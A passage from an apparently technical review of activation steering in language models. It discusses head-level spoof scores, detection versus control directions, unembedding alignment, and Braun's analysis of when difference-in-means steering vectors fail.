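$$\kappa_\alpha = \frac{\text{average change in a later head's score at strength } \alpha}{\text{standard deviation of that score}}$$

The "spoof score" is the slope of $\kappa_\alpha$ against $\alpha$, averaged over the later heads. A positive score means steering makes later heads respond as if the concept were present, and a negative score means they respond as if it were absent. The score distinguished the 45 inverted vectors from the 45 regular ones with an AUROC of 0.91. Its sign alone classified them with 82% accuracy.

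This matters for inference-time intervention, a widely used method that steers the heads that best detect a concept, all with the same sign. Some of those heads may counteract the others. Torop and colleagues reversed the sign for heads with a negative spoof score and tested the change by trying to promote and suppress each concept in each model. Results improved by 0.9% to 138% in 27 of 30 experiments, and the three exceptions were all in Qwen.

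### Predicting when steering will fail

One possible predictor of whether a direction will steer is the angle between the direction that detects something and the direction that changes the behaviour. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone (2026) found that from layer 5 onwards, a direction separated real from invented named entities with an AUROC of 1.000, but it was about 83 degrees from the direction that made the model refuse to answer. By contrast, a single direction both detected and changed whether a model wrote plain JSON or wrapped it in Markdown.

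The contrast comes partly from what each direction detects. A model may need several steps to get from recognising an invented name to refusing to discuss it. Choosing a format is itself a behaviour, so its detector is already closer to the output. On Gemma 2-2B-it, Galeone rotated the detection direction by 15 degrees towards the one that causes refusal. Steering with the rotated direction made the model refuse 73% of questions about one new category of entity and 60% about another, with a false-positive rate of 1.8%.

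Galeone nevertheless warns against using the angle to predict whether a concept is steerable. In a space with thousands of dimensions, many different directions can separate the same two groups perfectly, so the angle depends partly on which one the method returns. Galeone suggests checking instead whether the direction that changes the behaviour also works as a detector. This check is of limited use for predicting steerability in advance, because it requires finding such a direction first.

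*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) compares how well a small neural network can read a concept from an activation with how well the concept aligns with the final matrix that produces token probabilities. Across 24 families of concepts, better alignment with this matrix predicted stronger steering by difference in means. In the middle of Gemma-2-2B, the small network read all five families of factual concepts with a score above 0.7, but their alignment was zero and steering had no effect.

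The paper's explanation is that such concepts are present but nonlinearly encoded. That seems too strong, since a concept could lie along a single direction in a middle layer, and later layers could move it to one that the final matrix uses. Marks and Tegmark changed verdicts by steering before the model reached its answer, so early steering can work when later layers use the direction.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, investigated why steering with difference in means works for some behaviours and not others. The study tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions, such as whether to take 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. For each set, Braun computed a vector at layer 13 from 250 pairs of answers and tested it on 500 new questions. On average, steering raised the model's preference for the answer showing the behaviour,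 but it lowered that preference on about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across the datasets.

Two properties of the training activations predicted which behaviours were steerable. The first is how closely the difference within each pair points in the same direction as the average difference. If some pairs point one way and others almost the opposite way, their average describes few of them well. The second is how far apart the two kinds of answer lie along the steering vector, relative to their spread:

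$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}}$$

Here $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average scores of answers with and without the behaviour, and $\sigma_+$ and $\sigma_-$ are the standard deviations of those scores. If the averages are 1 and −1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, $d'$ is 4 and the two groups of scores hardly overlap. Raising both standard deviations to 2 lowers $d'$ to 1, and the groups then overlap heavily.

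High accuracy from a logistic regression probe is a less useful sign that a behaviour can be steered. In datasets that were hard to steer, the two groups overlapped along the difference in means, but logistic regression could still separate its training examples almost completely. These datasets had a lower $d'$ along the logistic regression direction than steerable behaviours did, which can't be seen from accuracy alone.

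This can be reconciled with the inverted vectors. Braun changed the whole residual stream, where the difference in means has some theoretical support, while Torop and colleagues changed individual heads. Good separation may therefore be a reasonable guide to how well a direction steers the residual stream, but an unsafe one for individual heads.

Braun also tried to make steering more reliable by changing the training prompts, using seven combinations of instructions, worked examples and prefilled answers. The resulting vectors were often very different, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but no type of prompt was clearly better. Steering still moved answers the wrong way on 29% to 43% of questions. Adding instructions or examples made the differences within pairs much more similar from one pair to the next, but steering didn't improve to match. Agreement between pairs can help identify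 behaviours that are hard to steer, but increasing it with better prompts doesn't seem to make them easier to steer.
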